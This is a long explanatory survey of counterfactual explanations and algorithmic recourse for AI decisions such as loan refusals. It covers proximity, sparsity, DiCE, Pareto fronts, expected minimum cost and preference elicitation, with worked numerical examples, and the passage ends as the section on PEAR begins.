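# Matching AI explanations to needs that users do not state: what studies with users have found

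## What an explanation of an AI decision is and which user needs stay hidden

Banks, employers and universities use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a place. Such a model takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a decision or a score. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to tell from the model itself why it produced a particular output. The field of explainable AI, or XAI, therefore develops methods to explain outputs after the fact. People want different things from an explanation, but the system that generates it usually has no record of what a particular user wants.

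The most common example in the literature is a refused loan. Suppose a woman applies for a $20,000 car loan. She earns $40,000 a year, has a credit score of 640 and has spent two years in her current job. The bank's model rejects her application, and the bank owes her an explanation.

### One refusal, three explanations

The bank could send her a counterfactual explanation, which states changes to a case that would have changed the model's decision, such as "You would have got the loan if you earned $10,000 more." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) made this form popular, partly as a way to satisfy European data protection law without disclosing the model. It is appealing because it gives a precise target, but it leaves out everything else that affected the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations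 and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows how this can go wrong. An applicant reads that she needs a higher income, so she moves to a better-paid job. The move resets her length of employment, which the model also uses but the explanation didn't mention, and her second application fails too.

American lenders already explain refusals with reason codes, which are ranked lists of the features that weighed most in a decision, without target values. US credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, in practice no more than four. The car buyer's letter might list "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "length of employment". Barocas and his co-authors describe two methods that the official guidance suggests for picking the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who just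 passed, or with the average among all applicants, and lists the factors where she falls furthest short. Neither method considers where the line between approval and refusal runs, so she learns what counted against her but not how much improvement would be enough. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) gives a real example, Code 24, "too many bankcards with high balance compared to credit limit", which leaves the applicant to guess how many cards are too many. Bank loans are the field's favourite example, but the same paper observes that the precise advice researchers assume does not seem to exist outside their papers, and that reason codes may be the closest thing in actual use.

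A third option is feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its part in the decision. The buyer might see −0.30 for income, −0.20 for credit score and +0.05 for length of employment. Unlike a reason code, these scores let her compare the sizes of the effects, but they still do not give her a target. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) distinguishes counterfactuals, which explain a decision, from feature importance, which explains a predicted score. Knowing that income lowered her score by 0.30 does not tell her whether a $5,000 raise would get her the car.

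Of the three, the counterfactual comes closest to offering recourse, a set of changes a person can make to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. But Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* that people learn from a counterfactual where they need to get to, but not how to get there.

### The counterfactual as a minimisation

Most methods find a counterfactual by solving a minimisation problem. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, a review from the insurer AXA and Sorbonne University, give the general form. Call the applicant's case x, the model f, and any altered version of the case e. Take all the altered cases that the model decides differently from x, give each a penalty, and return the one with the lowest penalty:

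e* = argmin pen(e), over all e for which f(e) ≠ f(x)

Every judgment about what makes a good explanation sits inside the penalty. The usual choice is some measure of distance from x, on the theory that smaller changes cost the person less effort. A common version is proximity: the total size of the suggested changes, each scaled by its feature's range, so that lower is closer. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, write it as

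Prox(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / Rangeᵢ

where x′ is the counterfactual and the sum runs over the features. Designers also care about sparsity, the number of features that a suggestion changes, where lower is sparser.

Now suppose that incomes in the bank's records span $100,000 from lowest to highest, credit scores span 550 points and loan amounts span $50,000. Suppose also that the model would approve the car buyer after any one of these suggestions:

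| Suggestion | Proximity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| A: earn $10,000 more | 10,000/100,000 = 0.10 | 1 |
| B: raise the credit score by 22 points and borrow $2,000 less | 22/550 + 2,000/50,000 = 0.08 | 2 |
| C: borrow $10,000 less | 10,000/50,000 = 0.20 | 1 |

A method that chooses the smallest overall change (proximity) returns B. A method that changes the fewest features (sparsity) and breaks ties by proximity returns A. Neither will return C, because A changes equally few features and is a smaller overall change. But C may be the only option she can act on this month, by buying an older car.

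The scaling is also questionable because it depends on the range of incomes in the bank's records. If that range had been only $50,000, the same raise would have scored 0.20, level with C, though nothing about the applicant had changed. Barocas and his co-authors make this objection with an example of two lenders. A year in the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's, so the two could give the same person different advice.

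One fix is to multiply each term of the sum by a weight for how hard that feature is for this person to change. Choudhury and colleagues call the result weighted proximity. It is a simple cost function, meaning a formula for how hard a suggested change is for a person. If the car buyer finds income and credit score five times as hard to change as the loan amount, A scores 0.50, B 0.24 and C 0.20, so C ranks first with the lowest score. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, which the bank does not have.

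### What the bank's records lack

The weights are one example of an unobserved need, which is anything about a user that determines which explanation serves them and that the system has not recorded. Unobserved needs can be divided into four kinds: the user's goal, knowledge, costs and circumstances.

Wachter and colleagues identified three purposes for explanations: understanding a decision, contesting it, and altering future decisions. These can call for opposite explanations. Someone who wants to reapply should hear about the features that are easy to change. Someone who suspects discrimination may need to see the features that are hard or impossible to change, and Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual made of easy changes could conceal a decision that depended largely on race. Worse, she might believe that the outcome had been within her control. In *Counterfactual Explanations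 and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) focus on contesting decisions. They examine how well counterfactuals help people detect the errors behind various kinds of faulty algorithmic decisions, and propose modifications to make them better suited to this. Goals also differ among people who want to reapply. A borrower who would accept only a low interest rate gains little from advice that leads to an expensive loan.

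"Raise your credit score by 22 points" is useful to a person who knows what affects a credit score. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) mention one practical step, which is to pay for some purchases with a debit card so that less of the credit limit is in use. A loan form doesn't record which applicants know this.

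Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, imagine a loan applicant who can easily raise their income, but by 10% at most, and who could raise their savings by 50%, but only with great difficulty. Working hard for six months to get a raise is pointless if six more months in the same job would also secure the loan. But income may be the right thing to highlight for someone who needs the money now and can move straight to a better-paid job. People also disagree about which changes are hard. In a pilot study with 20 crowd-workers by Choudhury's group, two participants both put the loan amount first when they ranked the possible changes, but one put credit score second and the other put it last.

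Counterfactual explanations can miss circumstances that are not in the data. Upadhyay and her co-authors give the example of a parent who can't take extra shifts because of childcare duties. The parent is still advised to earn $10,000 more, because childcare is not one of the model's features. In a similar case from Barocas and his co-authors, a person who is about to change jobs for better health insurance is refused credit and advised to build up length of employment.

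Budde and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, features that a person cannot act on at all, from soft constraints, which capture how difficult the remaining changes are. In their experiments, a system with only soft constraints still sometimes recommended changes to the features a person least wanted to change, so a large weight on income may not be enough to account for childcare. Hard constraints exclude such advice by construction, but the remaining recommendations were less plausible and more often failed to reverse the decision. Some people may have no route to approval that fits their lives, and a system with no record of their constraints will keep recommending changes they cannot make.

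### Why the needs stay hidden

User needs mostly stay hidden because nobody asks about them. A loan form collects information that helps predict repayment, and developers tend to choose an explanation method for reasons that have little to do with the person who will read the result. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Of these, 52.9% had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Feature attribution was the most common choice. Explaining the results to end users was a problem for 44.1%. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but they are consistent with developers producing explanations without a particular reader in mind.

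Asking people about their needs also creates risks for them. A lender that knew about an applicant's health, family and plans could tailor its advice to her, but it could also use that information against her. Barocas and his co-authors call this an autonomy paradox because the lender would have to intrude on people's lives to respect their choices.

People also have needs that they cannot put into numbers. Recourse algorithms usually require a cost for every feature, and Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, start from the difficulty of getting these costs by surveying people directly. The car buyer, for example, may well be unable to say how many times harder it is to gain 22 points of credit score than to borrow $2,000 less. Laugel and colleagues expect the same problem if a designer asks users what minimum level of sparsity they want.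 People probably could not even list, in plain words, every constraint that is relevant to the advice.

Users form other needs only when they see the options. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) makes the general point that context, presentation and cognitive biases shape preferences, especially ill-defined ones. The car buyer may never have considered an older car until she sees suggestion C, in which case no questionnaire beforehand would have revealed her willingness to buy one.

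Budde and her co-authors instead have users mark the features they cannot change, and rank or score the rest, before the system generates anything. They argue that these answers reflect a situation the person is already in. That seems right for childcare, which a parent can report at any time, but less convincing for the older car.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan had described much of this difficulty by 2019. Laugel and colleagues named it in 2023, when they listed "matching explanations to unobserved user needs" among the pitfalls of interpretability methods. They proposed diversity as a remedy, which means showing users several different explanations and letting them choose. They left user studies to future work.

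### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most papers on counterfactual explanations did not test them with users. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods across 117 papers and found that 36 papers (31%) included any user study. Only 25 tested the method they proposed, which is apparently the source of the much-quoted figure of 21% (25 of 117). Later papers often cite the 21% as the share with any user evaluation, which slightly understates how much was done. Only 7 of the 100 methods had been compared with another method in a user study. This lack of comparisons is the more serious problem, because without them nobody can tell which definition of a good counterfactual suits people better.

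Newer counts cover explainable AI as a whole, and they differ widely. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, began with 18,254 papers from a database search. They narrowed these to 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", read those, and found 128 with a human study, or 0.7% of the total. That figure is surely too low, because their list of phrases did not include "user study" and so the count missed any paper that described its experiment only in those words. Their findings about the 128 papers are more telling. Many of the evaluations only asked people whether they thought a method was explainable, yes or no, and 13 papers did not report how many people took part.

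Moshkovitz and her co-authors used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in 11% of them. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In an earlier survey cited by Suh's team, Nauta and co-authors reviewed 300 papers by hand and found user studies in one in five. A fair guess is therefore that between a tenth and a fifth of explainability papers at machine-learning venues include a user study. The samples differ too much to show whether such studies have become more common since 2021.

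Part of the reason is practical. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) acknowledges that recourse methods should be tested with real users, but says a proper test needs a realistic scenario in which a person feels unfairly treated by a machine's decision about their own life, which is hard to create. Public data can't replace such a test, because the standard datasets were built for other purposes and don't record anyone acting on advice. Upadhyay and her co-authors avoided this problem by asking participants to advise rejected internship applicants. That let them include circumstances unknown to the algorithm, though the participants had no internship of their own to lose.

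## The theoretical argument for offering several explanations

The idea of showing people several explanations is about as old as counterfactual explanation. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that a varied set of counterfactuals is often more informative than the single closest one. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the vast majority of work on individual decisions still covers only one type of counterfactual, the nearest case with a different outcome.

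Laugel and colleagues make the fullest case for showing several explanations. Designers want an explanation to have various good qualities, but these conflict. If a method returns only one explanation, its designers have to decide for the user which qualities to favor, and they rarely say why they chose as they did. If the system shows several, the user can decide.

### How a single answer hides a trade-off

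Designers most often ask for closeness and sparsity, but counterfactuals should have many other qualities. Some depend on data about other people. For example, a counterfactual should resemble real cases, because otherwise it may describe a person who could not exist. Others depend on which features the user can change, how those features affect one another, and which terms the user understands.

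A single explanation is rarely best on every measure. The car buyer received three suggestions: a $10,000 raise (total change 0.10), a loan $10,000 smaller (0.20), and a combined change to her credit score and loan amount (0.08). The combined change has the smallest total, but it is the only one that changes two features.

Suppose the bank adds a penalty λ for every feature changed. The raise then scores 0.10 + λ and the combined change scores 0.08 + 2λ. The bank recommends the combined change if λ is below 0.02 and the raise if λ is above 0.02. The bank cannot infer what λ should be from anything about the car buyer.

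Weighted sums like this one are common. Navas-Palencia (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling*, notes that the weights are hard to choose, especially when the criteria use different scales. The alternative is to rank the criteria by priority. Some methods search for the closest counterfactual among those that resemble enough real cases, while others find a close one first and then try to change fewer features. Many methods are search procedures with no explicit formula, so the trade-off is implicit in the code, and their designers may never have considered it.

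Laugel and colleagues ran a small demonstration of how much this matters. They trained one classifier on half-moons, an artificial dataset whose points form two interlocking crescents, and another on the Boston housing data. From each dataset they picked one case at random and looked for counterfactuals that were close to it and also lay in a dense region of the opposite class. They combined these two criteria in five ways:

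- a weighted sum of closeness and density
- the closest point among those in dense enough regions
- the densest point among those close enough
- closeness alone
- density alone.

The resulting counterfactuals were scattered across both datasets, in areas where the boundary between the classes looked different. This is thin evidence. It covers one case per dataset, and the scatter is pictured but not measured. Two of the five rules ignore one criterion completely, so it would be surprising if they agreed. The Boston picture also squeezes many features into two dimensions, which distorts distances. But the underlying point doesn't need much evidence, because the car buyer's λ already shows that when two criteria conflict, the rule for combining them affects the answer.

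A compromise can also be worse than either extreme. A weighted sum may return an explanation that is mediocre on every criterion, and the reader won't know what the designer gave up. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a method that balances closeness against respect for causal links. Its users may not realise that the advice could break those links, or that advice that respects them would take more effort.

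### The Pareto front

If no single trade-off suits everyone, a natural response is to show people the best available trade-offs, known as the Pareto front. An option is on the front when no alternative is better on one criterion and at least as good on all the others. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) borrows this idea from welfare economics and proposes that users choose from the front according to their own preferences or constraints.

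For the car buyer, the Pareto front under closeness and sparsity contains the raise and the combined change. It leaves out the smaller loan, even if that is the change she can act on, because the raise scores the same on sparsity and better on closeness. A Pareto front removes the need for a designer's arbitrary weights, but it can still omit the explanation a user needs if the designer measured the wrong things.

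Fronts can also contain too many explanations for a user to read. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) collects counterfactuals from several methods, keeps those on the front, and shows them all to the user if there are few. For longer fronts, it proposes the Ideal Point Method, which picks the option nearest to an imaginary one that is best on every criterion. The user doesn't have to answer any questions about preferences. But finding the nearest option requires a measure of distance across the criteria, which reintroduces the arbitrary trade-off at a later stage.

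Another objection, computing time, has weakened. Navas-Palencia rejected genetic algorithms, a common way to search for a Pareto front, because they were too slow. In one test in *P²CE* (2026), the new method took less than a second, while an older method that guarantees Pareto-optimal answers took 100 seconds.

### Facts that the data cannot hold

Some of the facts that determine which advice is useful are missing from the lender's data, so even a perfect rule for combining the criteria that a designer can compute would give some people bad advice.

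Barocas and colleagues add that hidden benefits cause the same problem as the hidden costs in the previous section's childcare and health-insurance examples. A raise gives the car buyer a better chance of a loan, but it also gives her more money for everything else. She might sensibly prefer it to a change that is easier by the lender's formula. To recognise this, the lender would have to know her other goals and how the same features affect them.

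Offering a single explanation also gives the lender a new kind of power, because it can resolve uncertainty about the applicant's preferences in its own favour. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that explains how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate most profitable to itself, when the applicant could have aimed for a lower one.

They see diverse explanations as a way for people to use what they know about their own lives, without first having to disclose it.

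This is only half a remedy, because the lender still decides which options go into the set.

### Three kinds of diversity

"Diverse" can mean several things, and Laugel and colleagues distinguish three.

Explanations that are diverse in criteria balance the same qualities differently. For example, the raise changes fewer features, but the combined change is smaller overall. Methods that generate such explanations usually pick points along the Pareto front, and one of these methods lets the user rank the criteria first.

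Explanations are diverse in feature values when the numbers in them are far apart. A method can divide the possible cases into regions, such as age groups, and find one counterfactual in each, or it can directly reward distance between counterfactuals. A $10,000 raise and a $30,000 raise count as diverse in this sense, although both require the car buyer to earn more.

Diversity in actions means that following each explanation would require the person to do something different. The explanations may change different features, as the raise and the smaller loan do, or change the same feature in opposite directions.

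The review argues that diversity helps users choose only if they can see it. The car buyer can see that one suggestion changes one feature and another changes two, but not that one of them lies in a denser region of the bank's records, so variety in density doesn't help her. Different actions are easy to see. Laugel and colleagues think different feature values don't meet any need that users have expressed, and serve mainly as a substitute for different actions. They make an exception for developers debugging a model.

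Nevertheless, 24 of the 33 methods in the review's table vary feature values (one of these also varies criteria), six vary actions, and three vary criteria alone. Ten have no explicit mechanism for diversity, and some of these rely on randomness in the search, which may produce near-duplicates. The mismatch is probably less severe than these counts suggest, because the categories overlap. Two suggestions that change different features also have different feature values, and a method that rewards distance will often find such pairs. The claim about visibility is also an argument rather than an empirical finding.

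In *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026) define visibility so that a program can measure it. Marie-Jeanne Lesot worked on both this paper and the 2023 review. The user supplies a vocabulary for each feature, such as "low", "medium" and "high", with gradual boundaries between them. A change is perceptible if it alters the words that describe the case. If the car buyer would call both 640 and 662 a "fair" credit score, that 22-point increase is imperceptible to her.

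They tested this on a model that predicts flight delays, using DiCE, a popular method for generating diverse counterfactuals. Only 30.8% of its counterfactuals were fully perceptible. Nearly all the rest mixed perceptible changes with imperceptible ones, which could mislead a reader about what it takes to change the prediction. A new variant of DiCE that searches in the user's vocabulary reached 100%, as its design guarantees. But the vocabulary was a common-sense one, and tests with users are still under way. People also sometimes need to know about changes that are not perceptible. For example, an applicant whose score is 22 points short wants to know that number, even if gaining those points would not change the word used to describe her score.

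### DiCE: rewarding distance between explanations

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE. It chooses all the counterfactuals in a set together. For an applicant x and a set of k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, it minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that fail to get the desired decision y, and falls to zero once the model's output is safely past the threshold. The next is the average distance from the applicant, which keeps the suggestions close to her. The last term rewards diversity. K is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries

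Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

and det(K) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if d is 1, and approaches 1 as they move further apart. In a larger set, two identical counterfactuals reduce the determinant to 0 however different the others are, so the formula discourages even one redundant pair.

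Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying various values. Suppose the bank applies these weights to choose two of the car buyer's three suggestions, with distances measured as before. All three would get her the loan, so the first term drops out:

| Pair shown | Average distance from applicant | Distance between the two | Determinant | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
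| Raise and combined change | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.28 | −0.24 |
| Raise and smaller loan | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.41 | −0.33 |
| Combined change and smaller loan | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.24 |

The bank would show her the raise and the smaller loan. This is the strongest case for diversity, because she sees the smaller loan, which closeness, sparsity and the Pareto front all left out. But the formula includes it only because it is far from the raise. An applicant who needed the combined change would have done better with the Pareto front.

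The formula can also give a better score to larger changes that help nobody. If the bank replaced the $10,000 raise with a $50,000 raise, the score would improve from −0.33 to −0.48, although the extra $40,000 is unnecessary. DiCE has a clean-up step that restores features to their original values where doing so would not alter the decision, but this applies only to small changes.

One published example shows that a diverse set of counterfactuals can still fail to give useful advice. A model predicted that a borrower with an income of about $70,000 would default on a loan from LendingClub, an online lender. DiCE produced four counterfactuals. One nearly doubled the borrower's income, one lowered it, and another added 14 years of credit history. All four also required a better loan grade, which LendingClub itself assigns, so a borrower who can't improve that grade can't use any of them. DiCE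 does let users rule out features or give them weights, and Mothilal and colleagues expect users or experts to do so in practice. But this requires information about users, and diverse counterfactuals were proposed because that information was missing.

DiCE worked well by its own measures. On four datasets, nearly all its counterfactuals changed the model's decision, even in sets of ten, whereas simpler methods returned more duplicates or failures as the sets grew. Its sets were more diverse than theirs, by a factor of up to eleven, and its counterfactuals were further from the original case.

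The paper tested DiCE with a very simple classifier instead of people. The classifier stood in for a person who sees the counterfactuals and guesses how the model treats similar cases. Its predictions from DiCE's examples were usually more accurate than those of a standard feature-attribution method. But on most datasets, it did about as well with counterfactuals generated without the diversity term. So the test supports showing examples, but gives little reason to think that making them diverse improves understanding.

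Laugel's group cites other evidence for that benefit, including an experiment by Bove and co-authors with several counterfactuals, and research on medical teaching in which using a single analogy for a complex concept risked leaving students with misconceptions.

### Expected minimum cost: covering different users

Diversity is an indirect way to reach people with different needs. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, propose a more direct one. They imagine many possible users, each with their own cost function, and look for a set that contains something cheap for each of them. For a set S and M possible cost functions C₁ to C_M, the expected minimum cost is

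EMC(S) = (1/M) Σᵢ minⱼ Cost(x, sⱼ; Cᵢ)

For each possible user, the formula takes the lowest loss among the options in the set, then averages these losses over all users. An option that is terrible for most users can therefore still be worth including if it is the best one for others.

A small example shows how this differs from diversity. Forget the car buyer's suggestions and take four new options, A to D. There are two types of applicant, equally common, and the lender can't tell them apart:

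| Option | Cost to type 1 | Cost to type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the lender can show only one option, it should show C, with an average cost of 5. If it can show two, it should show A and B. Each type then has an option that costs 2, so the expected minimum cost is 2, even though A and B are both worse than C on average.

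This assumes that people recognise which option is better for them. If they choose between A and B at random, their average cost is 6, compared with 5 for C alone. If they choose correctly with probability p, their average cost is 2p + 10(1 − p), so offering the pair is better than offering C only when p is greater than 0.625. That is not much better than chance, but these numbers are generous to the pair. If the better option cost each type 4 instead of 2, people would have to choose correctly more than 83% of the time.

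If the lender shows A and D, type 1 picks A at a cost of 2, and type 2 picks D at a cost of 9. The average cost is 5.5 even when everyone chooses perfectly, which is worse than showing C alone. A and D could involve completely different features and score highly on diversity, but that doesn't help type 2, for whom both options have a high cost.

### What the simulations found

To use expected minimum cost, a designer needs plausible cost functions. Yadav and colleagues had no data on real people's costs, so they generated cost functions at random. For each simulated user, the program picks some features that the user is willing to change and makes it impossible to change the others. It then randomly divides the user's preference among the chosen features, and changing a more preferred feature costs less. Costs also rise with the size of the change, which is measured partly in steps (going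 from high school to a master's degree is two steps) and partly by how many people in the data the user would overtake.

A search algorithm called Cost-Optimized Local Search (COLS) then looks for a good set. It starts with random variations on the applicant's case. In each round, it makes candidates by changing up to two features of each option in the current set, then calculates how the expected minimum cost would change if a candidate replaced an existing option. It makes only the swaps that lower this cost, so the set never gets worse, though it may not end up as the best possible set. A variant called P-COLS runs several searches in parallel and keeps the best result.

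The tests used Adult-Income, a set of US census records, and COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants. Each method produced ten options per simulated user. A user counted as satisfied if the easiest option for them had a difficulty score below 1, the score for one change of maximum difficulty. The main method compared was Actionable Recourse, which minimises a measure of difficulty that is the same for everyone.

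| Method | Adult-Income: users satisfied | Adult-Income: diversity | COMPAS: users satisfied | COMPAS: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-COLS | 75.8% | 25.6 | 83.7% | 29.4 |
| COLS | 72.6% | 25.8 | 82.2% | 29.3 |
| Actionable Recourse | 49.9% | 18.4 | 65.8% | 11.9 |
| Random search | 6.3% | 48.3 | 30.0% | 42.2 |
| DiCE | 2.5% | 3.9 | 0.4% | 11.3 |

On Adult-Income, COLS satisfied 23 percentage points more users than Actionable Recourse, and P-COLS satisfied 26 points more. On COMPAS, the differences were 16 and 18 points. Random search produced the most diverse sets on both datasets but satisfied far fewer users. DiCE's low diversity here is odd, because the method is designed to maximise diversity. It may be related to the simplified data, in which every category had only two values. With the full categories of Adult-Income, DiCE's diversity rose to 53.0, compared with 29.3 for COLS,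 but it still satisfied only 6.3% of users, compared with 72.7% for COLS.

In another experiment, Yadav and colleagues isolated the effect of the goal by giving the same basic search algorithm four different goals. The search satisfied 49.8% of users when it minimised expected minimum cost, about 10% when it optimised sparsity or proximity, and none when it maximised diversity. They conclude that diversity may not be necessary for satisfying users. The simulations also suggest that it isn't sufficient, as options A and D illustrate.

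It is unclear how far this applies to real people. In the main tests, the simulated users came from the same random process that COLS used to prepare its options. Their individual cost functions were new, but had the same general form as the ones COLS had used, an advantage the other methods lacked. The results held up when the users measured costs differently from the way COLS assumed, and fell by only about three points when they preferred to change different features. But all these users were variations on one invented design, and some were strange, such as one with 94% of their preference on capital losses, whose lowest-cost option was to lose money on an investment. The simulated users also always picked their lowest-cost option, so the results don't show whether real people would pass the 62.5% test.

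In the paper's one check with humans, three research assistants played the part of 100 simulated users, whose preferences they were given, and compared the advice from COLS with that from Actionable Recourse. They preferred COLS in 57% of cases and Actionable Recourse in 25%, and had no preference in the rest. This shows that people who are told a set of preferences can see that COLS fits those preferences better. However, the assistants were not choosing for themselves, and they had no doubt about what "their" preferences were.

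### How many options to show

Expected minimum cost can never rise when the set grows, because a user can always ignore a new option. Taken literally, the formula implies showing as many options as possible, but users have to read them all. Yadav and colleagues stopped at 30 because they thought more would be too hard to evaluate, and Mothilal and colleagues left choice overload, the mental effort of choosing among many options, to future research. An extra option can also be useful without lowering the expected minimum cost. Adding C to A and B leaves that cost at 2, but it gives a safe choice to people who aren't sure which type they are.

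Lenders have their own reason to keep the set small. Barocas and colleagues warn that each additional explanation reveals more about the model, and that enough of them would let an outsider reconstruct it. They expect firms worried about trade secrets or applicants gaming the system to resist giving people much freedom to explore. Small sets may be a workable compromise, since three to ten options satisfied nearly as many users as 30 in the simulations.

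## Learning preferences from questions: tests with simulated users

The methods in the previous section stop once they have given the applicant several options. If she then picks the smaller loan over the raise, she reveals something about how hard each change is for her, but DiCE doesn't use that information. Preference elicitation does use it. The term means learning what a user prefers from their answers to chosen questions, so that later suggestions fit better than the first ones.

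Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on simulated users, which are programs that answer questions according to an assumed cost function. The results are often impressive, but they apply to real users only if people answer roughly as the programs do.

### How an answer changes the estimate

Most elicitation methods run in a loop. The system starts with a range of cost functions that the applicant might have and shows her a few options, all of which would reverse the decision. She picks the one she would prefer to carry out. The system then gives more weight to the cost functions that make her choice likely and less to the others. After several rounds, it recommends the option with the lowest expected cost under the updated weights.

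Suppose the car buyer belongs to one of two equally common types. The first type finds it easier to earn $10,000 more, and the second finds it easier to borrow $10,000 less. People make mistakes, so suppose that each type picks its easier option with probability 0.88. If she picks the smaller loan, the probability that she is the second type rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 88%

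If a second answer agrees with the first, the probability rises to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or 98%. If it disagrees, the probability returns to 50%. This assumes the answers are independent. Repeating the same question would probably add little, because whatever confused her the first time would confuse her again.

Some questions give the system no information about the user. If the bank offers a choice between a $10,000 raise and a $50,000 raise, both types will choose the smaller raise equally often, so the estimate will stay at 50%. An elicitation method therefore needs a good rule for choosing questions.

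Budde and colleagues object that feedback on finished suggestions comes too late to prevent ones the user can't follow. The parent who can't take extra shifts might spend several rounds choosing between plans that all require them. Budde and colleagues see this kind of feedback loop as a possible second step, after users have stated their constraints and rankings.

### Turning comparisons into costs

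The simplest questions compare two features. Even people who can't put a number on the difference can usually say which is easier to change. To get numbers from such answers, Rawal and Lakkaraju use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each feature f a strength β_f, which here stands for how easy the feature is to change, and assumes that

P(f is easier than g) = e^β_f / (e^β_f + e^β_g)

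If applicants say that taking a smaller loan is easier than getting a raise in 88 of 100 comparisons, the loan amount's strength is higher than income's by ln(88/12), or about 2. Rawal and Lakkaraju use the negative of a feature's strength as the cost of changing it, so the cost of changing income would be about 2 higher than that of changing the loan amount. With many features, a program looks for the strengths that best fit all the answers, given a prior assumption about which strengths are plausible.

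Rawal and Lakkaraju had already used the model for a different purpose in *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020). They wanted to summarise the recourse that a predictive model offers to whole groups of people, so that decision-makers could check it for discrimination before using it. They proposed asking experts which features are harder to change. If experts disagree about whether it is harder to raise one's income or buy a car, for example, the model turns the split in their opinions into a difference in cost. But the resulting costs describe people in general, not any one applicant. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) used the model in a similar way for four actions by credit applicants, but with invented answers instead of experts' answers.

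It may seem that a ranking of the features would be enough, without any numbers. Rawal and Lakkaraju's 2024 paper shows that it isn't. In their example, an applicant can get a loan either by borrowing less and waiting until she is older, or by moving to the suburbs and earning more. She finds the loan amount easiest to change, followed by address, income and age. The first option therefore combines her easiest change with her hardest, while the second combines the two in the middle. To compare the options, the paper takes every pair of features with one from each option and averages the Bradley–Terry probabilities:

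| Ease of changing each feature (e^β) | Probability that the first option is easier |
|---|---|
| Loan amount 10, address 3, income 2, age 1 | 0.55 |
| Loan amount 10, address 9, income 8, age 1 | 0.32 |

The ranking is the same in both rows, but the better option differs. This is a problem for any system that collects only ranks, although Budde and colleagues' scheme also accepts scores.

This way of comparing options has its own weaknesses. Because it averages over pairs, a suggestion that changes three features counts as no harder than one that changes only one, if all the features are equally easy to change. It also ignores the size of the change, so a $1,000 raise counts as no easier than a $50,000 one. The 2020 paper used a separate measure for size.

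Some comparisons between single features also make no sense, such as whether a person's race or national origin is easier to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju therefore propose asking people to compare whole suggestions. If the applicant prefers the first option above, the program records that each feature in it is easier to change than each feature in the other. Some of these records will be wrong. For example, she may have chosen it only for the smaller loan, but the program also records that getting older is easier than moving house. Such errors should largely average out over many varied comparisons, but are unlikely to over a handful.

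The 2024 paper tested its method only on simulated users. The simulations covered models with 5 to 20 features, and the estimated strengths approached the true ones as the number of comparisons grew. Comparing whole suggestions also worked, though the paper does not prove that it always will. The simulated users were quite indecisive because their feature strengths lay between 0 and 1. Even with the widest possible gap between two features, they would name the easier one only 73% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues later fitted the same model to choices made by real people.

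### PEAR: choosing the most informative question

A fixed survey wastes questions on things the system could have guessed. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, Giovanni De Toni and his co-authors present PEAR (Preference Elicitation for Algorithmic Recourse), which chooses each question based on earlier answers.

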